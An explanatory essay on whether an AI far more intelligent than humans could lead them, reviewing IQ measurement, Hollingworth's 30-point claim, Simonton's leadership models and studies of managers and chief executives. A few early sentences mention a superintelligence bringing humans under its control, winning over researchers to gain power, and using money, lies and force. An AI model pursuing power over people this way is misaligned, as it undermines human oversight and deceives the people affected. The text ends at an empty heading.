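# Can a Vastly More Intelligent AI Lead Humans?

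## What is the intelligence-gap argument?

The intelligence-gap argument concludes that an AI far more intelligent than humans could not lead them, because leadership fails when leader and followers differ too much in intelligence. An older version concerns human leaders. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed decades ago that followers may not understand what brilliant leaders say. The newer version replaces the human leader with an AI and assumes a much larger gap.

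The question bears on catastrophic risk. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the argument in the philosopher's 2014 book, includes the premise that a superintelligent AI could bring humans under its control. In *Superintelligence 8*, members of a reading group on the book discussed winning over human researchers as one way for an AI to gain power. If people could not follow a mind so far above their own, winning them over would be harder or impossible, though the AI might still use money, lies and force.

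### Leadership and its neighbours

In this argument, leadership means getting people to pursue a common goal at least somewhat willingly. Suppose a woman's street floods every autumn because silt has filled the ditch behind the houses, and she wants her neighbours to dig it out before the rains. If they come to see the flooding as a shared problem and dig because they want the ditch clear, she has led them. A fair test is whether anyone keeps digging after she leaves.

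Once the neighbours are there, someone has to decide who digs where and how many wheelbarrows they need. This is management, which means organising work towards a goal that people have already adopted or an employer has set. Persuasion changes someone's mind but need not lead to joint effort. She can persuade the man at number 12 that the ditch caused last year's flood, and he may still stay indoors. If she pays him by the hour, he will dig, but he would also fill the ditch back in for the same pay. She would be deceiving the neighbours if she falsely told them that the council was about to fine every household with a blocked ditch, and coercing them if she threatened to slash the tyres of anyone who didn't come.

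Any of these might get the ditch cleared, and in practice they mix, since most leaders persuade and many managers lead. They need to be distinguished here because the intelligence-gap argument is only about leadership, so an AI that hires people or fools them does not refute it.

To lead the street, the woman also needs some idea of what her neighbours think and want. It helps to know that the man at number 12 thinks ditches are the council's job, and that he will come if his brother asks him but not if she puts a leaflet through his door. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict what they will do.

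### Why "an IQ of 1,000" means nothing

The argument relies on a distance between minds, and IQ, the familiar measure of human intelligence, does not supply one for machines. An IQ is a rank within a human population. Test publishers give a test to a large sample of people of similar age, set the average score at 100 and scale the scores so that one standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, equals 15 points, or 16 on some older tests. About one person in six scores above 115, and about one in 750 above 145. IQ has no underlying unit. Vernon wrote, in a discussion of how to interpret intelligence tests, that mental abilities have nothing comparable to centimetres or grams. Somebody with an IQ of 150 is therefore not 50% more intelligent than somebody with an IQ of 100.

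An AI "with an IQ of 1,000" would be 60 standard deviations above the human average. If IQ scores followed a bell curve exactly, about one person in 10^784 would score that high, and the highest scorer among the roughly eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. Most tests stop at 160 because too few people score higher for publishers to calibrate the scale.

An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning under the original definition either. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old scored 150. For adults, Vernon explains, they divided mental age by a constant such as 15, the age at which they believed intellectual growth reached its maximum. An adult would then need a mental age of 150 to score 1,000, and a mental age of 150 does not describe anyone's performance.

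The 2026 blog post *What AI scores while we can still keep score* rates a machine's mathematical ability by how rare a person of equal ability would be. The United States sends six students a year to the International Mathematical Olympiad from a birth cohort of about 4.1 million. That makes a team member about one in 680,000, which corresponds to a "Math-IQ" of 170. This method is reasonable for a single skill, but it stops working where the intelligence-gap argument begins, because no person can match a machine that beats every human.

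A single number may also not be able to describe an AI's intelligence. In people, skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar kinds. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that this does not hold for AI. In its example, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as some of the fruit being smaller than average, and every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to remain uneven, combining superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make. They conclude that a non-human's high score on an IQ test is little evidence of what else it can do.

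There is also some evidence against this view. A commenter on Gabriel Alfour's essay *There is no IQ for AI* cites a statistical analysis of 1,232 large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to predict text written mostly by humans, and usually trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. A single general factor accounted for 85% of the differences in the models' performance. Another commenter was not confident that the research was good. Even if it is, such a factor ranks LLMs against one another and would not measure the gap between any of them and a person.

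### Intelligence as achieving goals

Writers on AI therefore tend to use a different notion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. A person, an ape or a machine can have more or less of this ability, but it can't be placed on a single scale, because there are endlessly many goals and settings and no principled way to weight them. This notion is also close to a definition of power. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that, by such a definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

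A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. Bostrom later defined it as superior to humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Some people doubt that the concept is coherent. The psychologist Steven Pinker denied that it is in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson accepted the concept with a qualification. He could not state necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but he could name things an AI might do that would convince him it was superintelligent.

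The concept of vastly greater intelligence is probably coherent enough for the intelligence-gap argument. If a system is far better than the best humans at nearly every task anyone can list, it is ahead under almost any weighting of the tasks. It can then be true that the system is far ahead of us, even though it is meaningless to say that it is 900 points ahead. But the definition provides no way to compare that lead with the gap between, say, a clever general and his soldiers.

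### The argument in four steps

Nobody seems to have published the full argument. The version below is reconstructed from psychologists' idea that a leader can be too clever for the group and from the debate about what a superintelligence could get people to do.

1. To lead people, a leader must be able to predict how they will react, and they must be able to understand enough of what the leader says and proposes.
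2. Both the prediction and the understanding get worse as the gap in intelligence between leader and followers grows.
3. A superintelligence would be much further from humans than any human leader is from his or her followers.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could not lead humans.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because prediction and understanding can get worse as the gap grows and still be good enough for leading. The neighbours may understand only half of an explanation of drainage and still dig in the right place. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 must be that beyond some size of gap, prediction or understanding falls below the minimum that leading requires, and premise 3 must be that a superintelligence is beyond that size. These premises are considerably harder to prove than a decline in prediction or understanding.

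The premises concern the gap in intelligence between leader and followers, so the leader's own level matters only because it affects that gap. A leader who is too intelligent to lead a crew of average ability well might do well with a crew of engineers. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, raises the possibility that the point at which a leader's extra intelligence stops helping in a workplace depends on how intelligent the team is.

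Premise 1 combines two abilities. Downward modelling is the more intelligent party's ability to understand and predict the less intelligent one. Upward comprehension is the less intelligent party's ability to understand what the more intelligent one says and proposes. Either ability can exist without the other. A shepherd can predict his flock well enough to get it through a gate, even though the sheep understand nothing of the plan. (He does not lead them in the sense used above, because they share no goal with him.) A mathematician may explain a proof so clearly that all the students follow it, and still have no idea which mistakes they will make in their homework.

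Because leading requires both good enough downward modelling and good enough upward comprehension, the argument succeeds if either one fails. A defender can grant that a superintelligence would predict people superbly and still argue that it could not lead them because they would not understand it well enough. To refute the argument, a critic has to show either that both abilities persist despite the gap in intelligence or that leading does not require both.

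If a superintelligence were in charge of the ditch, the two failures would look quite different. If its downward modelling failed, the AI might send the man at number 12 a flawless analysis of the water table and expect him to turn up on Saturday, when he needed his brother to talk to him. If upward comprehension failed, the AI might correctly tell everyone to leave the ditch alone and dig up the far end of the playing field, but no resident could check its reasons.

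The intelligence-gap argument depends on how much people must understand in order to be led. People follow surgeons and ship's captains without being able to check their reasons, so they don't need to fully understand a leader's thinking. They seem to need something like knowledge of the goal and their own part in it, and grounds to trust the leader. The less they need to understand, the more intelligent an AI could be than the people it leads.

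The claim about downward modelling seems the stranger of the two, because a more intelligent mind should presumably be better at predicting other minds. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* suggests that forecasts of human societies may be like long-range weather forecasts, where complexity and noise grow until even a superhuman forecaster has only a limited advantage. But that noise hampers human leaders too, and premise 2 requires a difficulty that grows with the intelligence gap. The most likely one is that a leader expects followers to see what seems obvious to the leader.

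Premise 3 is also open to doubt. People usually expect an enormous gap because humans are so far above other animals, which suggests that the range of possible intelligence is wide. The essay *How smart are humans* speculates that humans may be only modestly cleverer than other primates (1.5 times, say), with language accounting for most of the difference, and that language may be an advantage a species gains only once. In that case AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". Commenters replied that a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors would amount to a god, and that AI systems could copy knowledge directly to one another.

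Those replies are strong as claims about power, but power is different from I.Q.-style distance, and it is less clear that speed and copying would make a machine harder to follow. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes several forms of superintelligence that Bostrom considers, including a team of Einsteins and a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about the problem. The second mind would be astonishingly fast, but it would still produce general relativity, which physics students learn every year. Premise 3 is most convincing for a superintelligence whose thinking is different in quality from ours, so that people couldn't understand even its finished conclusions.

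### Which intelligence?

Whether the argument can work depends on what "intelligence" covers. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes, and mostly agrees with, a common view among people who debate AI risk that charisma is a facet of intelligence because it happens in the brain. If intelligence includes the skill of understanding people and winning them over, then a vastly more intelligent system has vastly more of that skill too. The conclusion that it could not lead would then be false by definition.

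So the argument must mean intelligence in a narrower sense, roughly the abstract reasoning and problem-solving that IQ tests sample in people. The word "almost" in the definition of superintelligence allows for this, since a system could exceed the best humans in almost every cognitive task and still be worse than many of them at leading a street of neighbours. But if the system lacked social skill only because its developers never trained it for any, that would not be enough for the argument, because more training might fix it. The system's advantage in reasoning must itself make it a worse leader, in a way that social training and a patient choice of words could not repair.

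## Where does the idea that a leader can be too intelligent come from?

The idea goes back at least to Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, who searched for extremely intelligent children in and around New York from 1916 until her death in 1939. She began when she was teaching a course on mentally deficient children and wanted to test a bright child in front of the class for contrast. The eight-year-old boy she tested reached the top of the new Stanford-Binet intelligence test, with an IQ of at least 187. She went on to test thousands of children and found only twelve who scored 180 or more. Her husband, Harry Hollingworth, published her unfinished book in 1942, using papers she had already written for its last chapters.

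Hollingworth (1942) wrote in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* that a child who leads others of the same age must be "more intelligent, but not too much more intelligent" than they are. She said that leadership generally fails to form, or breaks up, when the gap exceeds about 30 IQ points, though she allowed for rare exceptions. The 30-point limit that people often attribute to her is therefore a rule of thumb about children.

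She wrote that observation suggests the limit, but she did not say how many groups she had observed, how she had decided who was leading, or why the limit was 30 points rather than 20 or 50. The twelve children in the book cannot be the basis for the number, because all of them were at least 80 points above the average child. If all twelve had failed as leaders, that would show only that the limit was somewhere below 80. The figure may come from watching the gifted children in the special classes she helped to run in New York schools, but that is a guess.

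She did describe children's play in detail. In 1931 she knew of six young children with IQs above 180, and five of them had obvious difficulty playing with others. The sixth went to a private school where a number of pupils scored above 140. A six-year-old with an IQ of 187 wanted to organise games into complicated patterns with a distant goal, and he used words his playmates did not know. They resented his efforts. When he tried to join older children, whose mental age matched his, they rejected him as a baby, and he fell back on arithmetic, collecting, books and imaginary friends.

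A seven-year-old with an IQ of 178 took his favourite books to school to show the other third-graders. They made fun of him, threw the books on the floor and pulled his hair, and he went home in tears because they wouldn't read.

The six-year-old's playmates could not understand him because they did not know his words. The seven-year-old misjudged other children, expecting them to like what he liked. Hollingworth believed that many gifted people never learn how different most others are from them, and that this mistake had led mobs to kill many reformers.

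It is hard to tell how much of the children's trouble came from their intelligence, because schools often moved gifted children up a grade or more, which made them younger and smaller than their classmates. Hollingworth noted that a very young pupil in high school was less likely to win an elected post because of his size, voice and childish clothes. She also reported that the difficulties shrank each year as gifted people grew up and found others like themselves.

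Another reason for caution is that testers then calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by his actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who scored 187 had a mental age of about twelve, so he and his playmates were effectively at different stages of childhood. The same difference in IQ does not separate adults in this way, since a 35-year-old who scores 187 does not have the interests of a 65-year-old.

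Hollingworth described one exception to her rule. An eleven-year-old boy with an IQ close to 180 ran for class president at a senior high school, where his classmates were about sixteen. A rival's supporter told the class that they didn't want a president in knee pants. The boy gestured to a portrait of George Washington and pointed out that Washington was wearing knee pants when he became the father of his country. The boy won by a large majority. Hollingworth credited his audacity, good humour and genuine wish to be a popular leader, and thought he knew how to relate to the others despite their differences.

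The victory is a little less surprising given the boy's mental age, which on paper was nearly 20. He may have been closer in ability to his sixteen-year-old classmates than to most eleven-year-olds. But he was five years younger than the people he was asking to follow him, and he needed only a joke to turn that to his advantage.

The 30-point rule is hard to reconcile with another of Hollingworth's claims. She thought an IQ between about 125 and 155 was best for a successful and well-rounded life, partly because children in this range win their peers' confidence and so become leaders. A child with an IQ of 155 is 55 points above the average, so both claims can be true only if the followers are also well above average. That is possible, since she observed that neighbourhoods and schools tend to bring similar children together. She described only those with IQs of 170 or more as too intelligent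 for most people to understand.

### The "communication range"

People online also attribute a broader claim to Hollingworth, that two people whose IQs differ by more than 30 points, or two standard deviations (SDs), cannot have a meaningful conversation. The blogger Neuroskeptic looked for the source and concluded in *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* (2017) that Hollingworth neither used the term nor explicitly discussed the idea.

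The claim that genuine communication becomes impossible beyond some difference in intelligence seems to have started in 1987 with Grady Towers, a member of several high-IQ societies. He inferred it from Hollingworth's passage on leadership, which he quoted in his article "The Outsiders." The article appeared in the journal of the Prometheus Society, which admits people who score above the 99.997th percentile. Neuroskeptic considers the inference a significant logical leap, because Hollingworth was writing about leadership among children.

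That criticism seems right. Leading people takes more than being able to talk to them, so an intelligence gap can prevent leadership without preventing conversation. For example, a girl may chat happily with a classmate she would never pick as captain.

The "two standard deviations" don't come from the leadership passage either. Hollingworth's preface measures the spread of IQ in probable errors, each about two-thirds of a standard deviation (SD), and puts one probable error at 8 IQ points. That implies an SD of about 12 points, which would make 30 points equal to 2.5 SDs. An editor's note corrects the probable error to about 11 points, which makes 30 points a little under two SDs.

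The underlying worry is older than Towers, though. Hollingworth wrote that the six-year-old and his playmates literally could not understand each other. But the boy's IQ was 87 points above average, so we can learn little from his case about a gap of 30 points.

### From children to adults

Research on adults produced a similar idea. In a 1948 survey of studies of personal factors in leadership, Ralph Stogdill found that leaders tended to be somewhat more intelligent than the people they led, but that a very large difference seemed to be a disadvantage.

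In 1969 the psychologist Cecil Gibb applied the idea to politics, writing that more intelligent rulers govern better, yet "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) quote this remark, which they call cynical, in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* As an example, they write that the more brilliant American presidents seem to have performed better in office, but the brightest of them won their elections by the narrowest margins.

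Gibb was describing whom people accept as a leader, and he conceded that the more intelligent leader would govern better. The intelligence-gap argument also depends only on the claim about acceptance, so someone making it can agree that a superintelligence would have excellent plans.

### Simonton's four models

Dean Simonton turned the idea into a mathematical theory in 1985. *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his summaries of his own publications, describes four models of how a person's intelligence affects their influence over other group members, each adding to the one before. He deduced the models from assumptions, such as that intelligence follows a bell curve and that more intelligent people are better at solving problems and express themselves in more sophisticated ways.

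Here z is how far the leader scores above the group's average, in standard deviations (SDs). If the group's scores follow a normal distribution, Φ(z), the normal cumulative distribution, is the share of the group that scores below the leader. The IQs below assume an average of 100 and an SD of 16.

Model 1 assumes that only problem-solving matters and that people accept influence from anyone more intelligent than themselves. Influence is then

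Φ(z).

In this model, a leader of average intelligence can influence half the group. One SD more, an IQ of 116, raises the share to 84%, and another SD raises it to 98%. Simonton estimates that extra intelligence makes a negligible difference to influence beyond an IQ of about 120, but in the model it never reduces a leader's influence.

Model 2 adds comprehension. People who are too far below the leader cannot follow what he or she says or proposes, and Simonton set the limit at about one SD. The leader can therefore influence only those who score less than one SD below:

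Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1).

This is the share of the group inside a window one SD wide, with the leader at its upper edge. The window holds the most people when it is centered on the group's average, where the bell curve is highest. The leader is then half an SD above average, at z = 0.5 or an IQ of 108, and can influence everyone between 92 and 108, who make up 38.3% of the group. A more intelligent leader would lose more people at the bottom of the window than they would gain at the top.

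Model 3 adds criticism. Members who are more intelligent than the leader can challenge the leader's competence, so Simonton subtracted their share, 1 − Φ(z), from the share who can follow:

Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

Hollingworth had noticed something similar in families. She wrote that a child more intelligent than both parents would inevitably lose respect for their opinions and might end up telling them what to do.

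The peak of Model 3 takes a little calculus. Let φ be the height of the bell curve. When the leader moves up slightly, each person whom the leader overtakes counts twice, once as a new potential follower and once as a critic who has gone. The gain is therefore 2φ(z). The loss at the bottom of the window is φ(z − 1). Influence is greatest where the two are equal:

φ(z − 1) = 2φ(z).

Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), the ratio φ(z − 1)/φ(z) simplifies to e^(z − 1/2). Setting that equal to 2 gives

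z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19,

which is an IQ of about 119. Critics therefore push the ideal leader up by about 11 points compared with Model 2. Even at this peak, 31% of the group can follow the leader and 12% are in a position to criticise.

| Leader's z | IQ | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 34.1% | −15.9% |
| 0.5 | 108 | 69.1% | 38.3% | 7.4% |
| 1.19 | 119 | 88.4% | 30.7% | 19.1% |
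| 2 | 132 | 97.7% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 148 | 99.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 180 | almost 100% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Model 4 allows for differences in average intelligence between groups, such as a juvenile gang and a national parliament. The ideal leader's IQ rises or falls with the group's average. If the average is 110, the peak of Model 3 moves from 119 to about 129. The best gap between the leader's IQ and the group's average also depends on the group's purpose. Simonton gives a range of 8 to 20 points, with smaller gaps where getting along matters most and larger ones where the task does. Antonakis and colleagues, who tested the theory on middle managers in 2017, derived a peak of about 124 for them.

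### A leader five standard deviations above the group

Simonton's theory is about people who differ by a few dozen IQ points at most, but the intelligence-gap argument depends on what happens at the far end of the curve. For a leader at z = 5, Model 2 gives Φ(5) − Φ(4), or about 0.00003, so only about 3 people in 100,000 could follow the leader. The most intelligent person alive would be at about z = 6.3, so a leader beyond about z = 7.3 would have no potential followers. If Model 2 holds this far out, the intelligence-gap argument succeeds easily.

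There is some reason to doubt that it does. On this scale, z = 5 is an IQ of 180, roughly that of the eleven-year-old who became class president. Under Model 2, he would have needed a school of about 32,000 pupils to expect a single follower. This is only an anecdote, and his classmates were older than he was and probably brighter than average, but the model's prediction was still very far off.

The extrapolation also depends heavily on the width of the window. Suppose that people can follow a leader up to w SDs above them. The peak of Model 3 is then at

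z = w/2 + (ln 2)/w,

which gives 1.19 when w = 1. This peak barely moves for moderate values of w. Any window between about 11 and 32 IQ points puts it between 119 and 122. But the share of people who can follow a leader at z = 5 rises over the same range from about 1 in 100,000 to about 135 in 100,000. With a window of five SDs it would be half the population.

Even if studies of managers find a peak near an IQ of 120, as the theory predicts, they cannot show how far below the leader's IQ people can be and still understand the leader. The extrapolation to a superintelligence depends on the width of that window. Hollingworth's 30-point limit, read as a window, is almost twice as wide as Simonton's, and neither figure is backed by a measurement of where understanding stops. A sharp limit is also implausible. Simonton's model counts someone 15 points below the leader as a full potential follower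 but excludes someone 17 points below.

Model 2 also counts only direct influence. Three people in 100,000 is about 250,000 worldwide, and a leader at z = 5 might lead them, while they in turn led others. Each link in such a chain would need to span only one SD. Generals do something similar when they give orders to colonels rather than privates. A chain of people would not help an AI that was more than one SD above the cleverest human, but a chain that began with less intelligent AI systems might.

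### Does a leader have to talk over people's heads?

The most important assumption in Model 2 is that leaders express themselves at their own level, whether or not listeners can follow. Antonakis and colleagues explain that if leaders could simplify their message, and people both less and more intelligent than they are accepted it, comprehension would no longer matter and Model 1 would apply. More intelligence would then never reduce a leader's influence. Keeping the critics from Model 3 would not change this, since Φ(z) − [1 − Φ(z)] also always rises with z.

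The assumption that highly intelligent leaders won't simplify their ideas may seem strange, since good teachers simplify all the time. Antonakis and colleagues give two reasons why leaders might avoid simplifying. It may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners, and it may make the leader look unsophisticated to those who are equally or more intelligent. There is separate evidence on how well explanation can bridge a gap in intelligence.

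Both reasons partly hold for a human leader who gives one speech to a mixed audience. If the speech is simple enough for the slowest listeners to follow, the quickest may think the speaker has nothing more to offer. But the slowest can't follow a speech pitched at the quickest, so the leader loses some support either way.

An AI that can talk to each person separately doesn't have to make this choice. It could give the hydrologist at number 3 the full analysis of the flooding and tell the man at number 12 that silt is blocking the ditch. The worry about looking unsophisticated also largely disappears, because no human is a superintelligence's equal or superior, and people who know more than their neighbours about drainage can have the technical version.

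Condescension is harder to dismiss. People would know that the AI was simplifying for them, and some would resent it however tactful the AI was. But patients generally accept simplified explanations from their doctors, and an AI could let people choose how much detail they want, which would give those who asked for a simpler explanation less reason to take offence. Resentment would probably make some people harder to lead, but this effect seems much too weak to produce a limit of 16 points or any other fixed gap.

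Speaking to people separately creates its own difficulty, because leadership needs a common goal and neighbours talk to each other. If the man at number 12 and his brother find that the AI has given them different reasons for digging, they may conclude that it is manipulating them. The explanations can differ in detail and vocabulary, but they must be consistent.

Simpler words also don't make a plan simpler. Scientific American reports that one of Simonton's concerns was that a brilliant leader's solutions could be more complicated to implement. An AI could propose a plan that people can carry out, such as clearing the ditch, even if it knew of a more elaborate one that would work better. It would give up part of its advantage to keep its followers, but it would still be leading them. The problem would be more serious if every plan worth proposing were beyond human understanding, but nothing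 in Simonton's models suggests that.

Antonakis and colleagues also mention that a leader who seems too cerebral may come across as aloof and unrepresentative of the group. Careful wording might not fix this. An AI doesn't live on the street and has no cellar to flood, so some residents may refuse to follow it. But they would have the same reason to refuse an AI that was no more intelligent than they are.

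## Do very intelligent people lead worse?

More intelligent people are slightly better leaders on average. It is less clear whether the most intelligent people lead worse than people who are merely bright. The main evidence that they do comes from one study of managers.

*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found an average correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This figure corrects for imprecise measurement. It rises to .27 after a further correction for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples, which makes any effect look smaller. Even at .27, intelligence would account for only about 7% of the differences in leadership.

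A positive correlation is compatible with the peak that Simonton predicted, because a correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose five managers have IQs of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and their staff rate them 2.0, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0 and 2.7 out of 4. The correlation is .73, and the best-fitting straight line predicts the highest rating for the manager with an IQ of 130, but the staff rated that manager below the ones with IQs of 110 and 120.

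If the true relationship is a parabola and the leaders' scores are spread symmetrically around their average, the best-fitting straight line has the same slope as the parabola at that average. A positive correlation then means only that the leaders' average score is below the peak. The result from the 151 samples is therefore equally compatible with a peak and with no peak.

### A search for the peak

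Antonakis and colleagues looked for the peak directly. They studied 379 middle managers in 30 countries, most of them from seven multinational companies in industries such as insurance, food and banking. The researchers got raters' names from the companies' human resources offices so that managers couldn't choose friendly raters. The managers were rated anonymously by 2,905 people, an average of between seven and eight per manager. Most raters were subordinates, and the rest were peers and bosses. They scored each manager's behaviour on 13 scales, ten of which cover things people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others, setting a strategy and helping people reach their goals.

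The researchers also gave managers the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test, but they could not give it to every group, so they had complete data for only 171 of the 379. These 171 had an average IQ of about 111, with a range of about 82 to 146.

The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

rating = a + b × IQ + c × IQ² + other factors,

where the other factors were age, sex, personality, company, country and year. If c is negative, the curve bends downwards and has its peak at an IQ of −b/2c. They found a statistically significant downward bend on eight of the ten scales, though one of the eight passed only a looser test than usual. The peaks fell between 117 and 122, with an average of 120. Simonton's theory had led the researchers to expect 124, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

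At an IQ of 106, below the peak, ratings rose by .55 SDs for each extra SD of intelligence, which was about 12 IQ points in this sample. At an IQ of 128, above the peak, they fell by .61 SDs. The raters' satisfaction with the manager and their opinion of the manager's effectiveness also peaked at an IQ just below 120.

The researchers also expected that bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions or waiting for things to go wrong before acting, would be least common among managers near the ideal IQ. But they found no significant relationship between intelligence and these behaviors.

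The curve explains little of the variation in managers' ratings. Adding the squared term accounted for a further 3.4% of the variation on average, while the straight-line term had added only about half a percent. Age, sex, personality and intelligence together accounted for 22%, and agreeableness was one of the stronger predictors. The curve is probably not just noise, though. When the researchers predicted each manager's ratings from everyone else's data, their errors were 11% larger if they left intelligence out.

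### How bad is the decline?

The parabola is symmetrical around its peak at an IQ of 120, so people would rate a manager with an IQ of 130 the same, other things being equal, as one with an IQ of 110, which is about the sample average. A manager with an IQ of 146, the highest in the study, would get the same rating as one with an IQ of 94. The intelligence-gap argument requires a gap at which leadership fails, but even if this curve is exactly right, it only shows leadership getting somewhat worse.

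The parabola may also exaggerate the decline. If ratings really climb steeply up to an IQ of about 120 and then level off, as influence does in Simonton's first model, the squared term would still be negative, and the fitted curve would still come down because a parabola cannot level off. The researchers could have checked this by fitting a separate line to the managers above the peak, but they did not, and they would have had few people to fit it to. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 managers were above 120 and about ten were above 130. The bend became stronger when the researchers removed the highest scorer as a possible outlier, so it does not depend on that one person. But there is better evidence that the relationship bends than that it turns down.

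A further problem is how people become managers. Suppose a company promotes anyone who is either brilliant or very good with people. Among those it promotes, the brilliant ones will tend to be worse with people, even if the two qualities are unrelated among people in general. Their staff may then rate them poorly for being worse with people rather than for being too intelligent.

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* that when firms promote their best salespeople, sales performance can be negatively correlated with later performance as a manager, even if greater skill makes people better managers. The 2017 study hints at such a pattern, since its more intelligent managers were somewhat less extraverted and less conscientious. Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for both traits, but they relied on the managers' descriptions of their own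 personalities, which are a poor substitute for a measure of skill with people. They also note that none of the companies reported selecting managers by intelligence score. This is only weak evidence that intelligence didn't affect who became a manager, because a boss can notice that someone is brilliant without a test.

The most serious limitation for the intelligence-gap argument is that the researchers didn't test the subordinates' IQ. They assumed that the teams averaged about 106, based on the test publisher's figures for clerical workers, and added 18 points to get the expected peak of 124. When the peak came out at 120, they suggested that the teams' average might be 4 points lower than they had assumed, or that these managers' jobs depended more on relationships than on tasks. Both explanations are possible, but without the subordinates' scores, we can't tell whether ratings fell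 because of the gap between manager and team or because highly intelligent managers have traits that would put off any team.

The study also measured opinions of leaders, not what their teams achieved. The researchers stress that a very intelligent manager might be effective without seeming so. This limitation matters less here than it would to a company choosing managers, because leadership requires some willingness from followers, and their opinion of a leader probably reflects that willingness better than profits do. Still, people can follow a manager even if they give him or her a lukewarm rating.

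### Managers chosen by lottery

Weidmann and colleagues avoided the promotion problem by choosing managers at random. They brought 555 people, mostly graduate students, into a laboratory and put them in teams of one manager and two workers. Each team solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was its result on the type it did worst on. The manager decided who worked on what, and had to notice which type of problem the team was falling behind on. Each manager worked with four different teams, so the researchers could separate the manager's contribution from the luck of having good workers.

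The workers got a fixed fee however well the team did, so managers could not motivate them with money. That makes the task a little more like leadership as this report defines it, though most of it was still management.

In about half the sessions, managers were chosen by lottery. Only fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and skill at allocating limited resources consistently predicted how much these managers added to their teams. Scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes were not a strong predictor. In the other sessions, the people who most wanted to be in charge became managers, and their teams did about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. The researchers compare this loss to having a manager whose fluid intelligence is one standard deviation lower.

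The experiment is good evidence that intelligence helps managers get results, but weaker evidence about whether that benefit peaks. Only 90 managers were chosen by lottery, so very few can have been much more intelligent than their teams. They also worked with each team for only about 15 minutes, which gave workers little time to tire of a manager they found hard to follow.

### Chief executives and politicians

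Antonakis and colleagues expected the ideal IQ to be much higher for chief executives than for middle managers, because a chief executive's job is more about tasks and less about relationships. They thought there might be no IQ above which chief executives lead worse.

Swedish military records allow a partial check. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978 took ability tests for military service at about 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the scores of 1.3 million of these men with their later careers, including 26,000 who became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of all the men, which is equivalent to an IQ of only about 114.

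Very high scores are rare, so this result alone does not show that the ideal IQ is well short of genius. The table makes a more informative comparison, between the share of chief executives at each level and the share of all men. The percentages are from the study, and the IQs are approximate conversions.

| Score at 18 | Approximate IQ | Share of all men | Share of large-company chief executives | Ratio |
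|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest six bands | below 110 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 |
| Seventh band | 110–118 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 |
| Eighth band | 118–126 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |
| Top band | above 126 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 |

Men in the top band, with IQs above 126, were the most likely to run a large company, although that is well past the peak for middle managers. Adams and colleagues also found that chief executives' pay and the size of their companies rose steadily, and almost linearly, with a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Personality, which psychologists had judged in an interview at the same age, mattered more than cognitive ability.

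These results show who becomes a chief executive, which is different from who can lead. Boards appoint chief executives, and a board may like a candidate whom the staff would find remote. A chief executive also deals mostly with other senior managers, who are probably well above average in intelligence. Since the test puts everyone in the top 4% into one band, the results could also hide a decline among the very highest scorers.

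If few very intelligent people hold top jobs, the reason may be that they don't want them, rather than that people refuse to follow them. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the smartest people may not think the pressure and uncertainty of the job are worth the money.

Politicians have to win over voters as well as party selectors, so they are a better test of whether people accept clever leaders. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) used Swedish population records and found that municipal politicians and members of parliament were, on average, more intelligent than the people they represented. This is evidence against the view that voters want leaders no brighter than themselves, but it is consistent with Simonton's theory, which also predicts that leaders will be above average.

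There is also evidence about how well American presidents perform. Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of .55 between estimates of presidents' intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance in office. The estimates are necessarily indirect, and with only 41 presidents in the data, the researchers did not test whether the ratings peak at some level of intelligence and then decline.

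### Is high intelligence harmful elsewhere in life?

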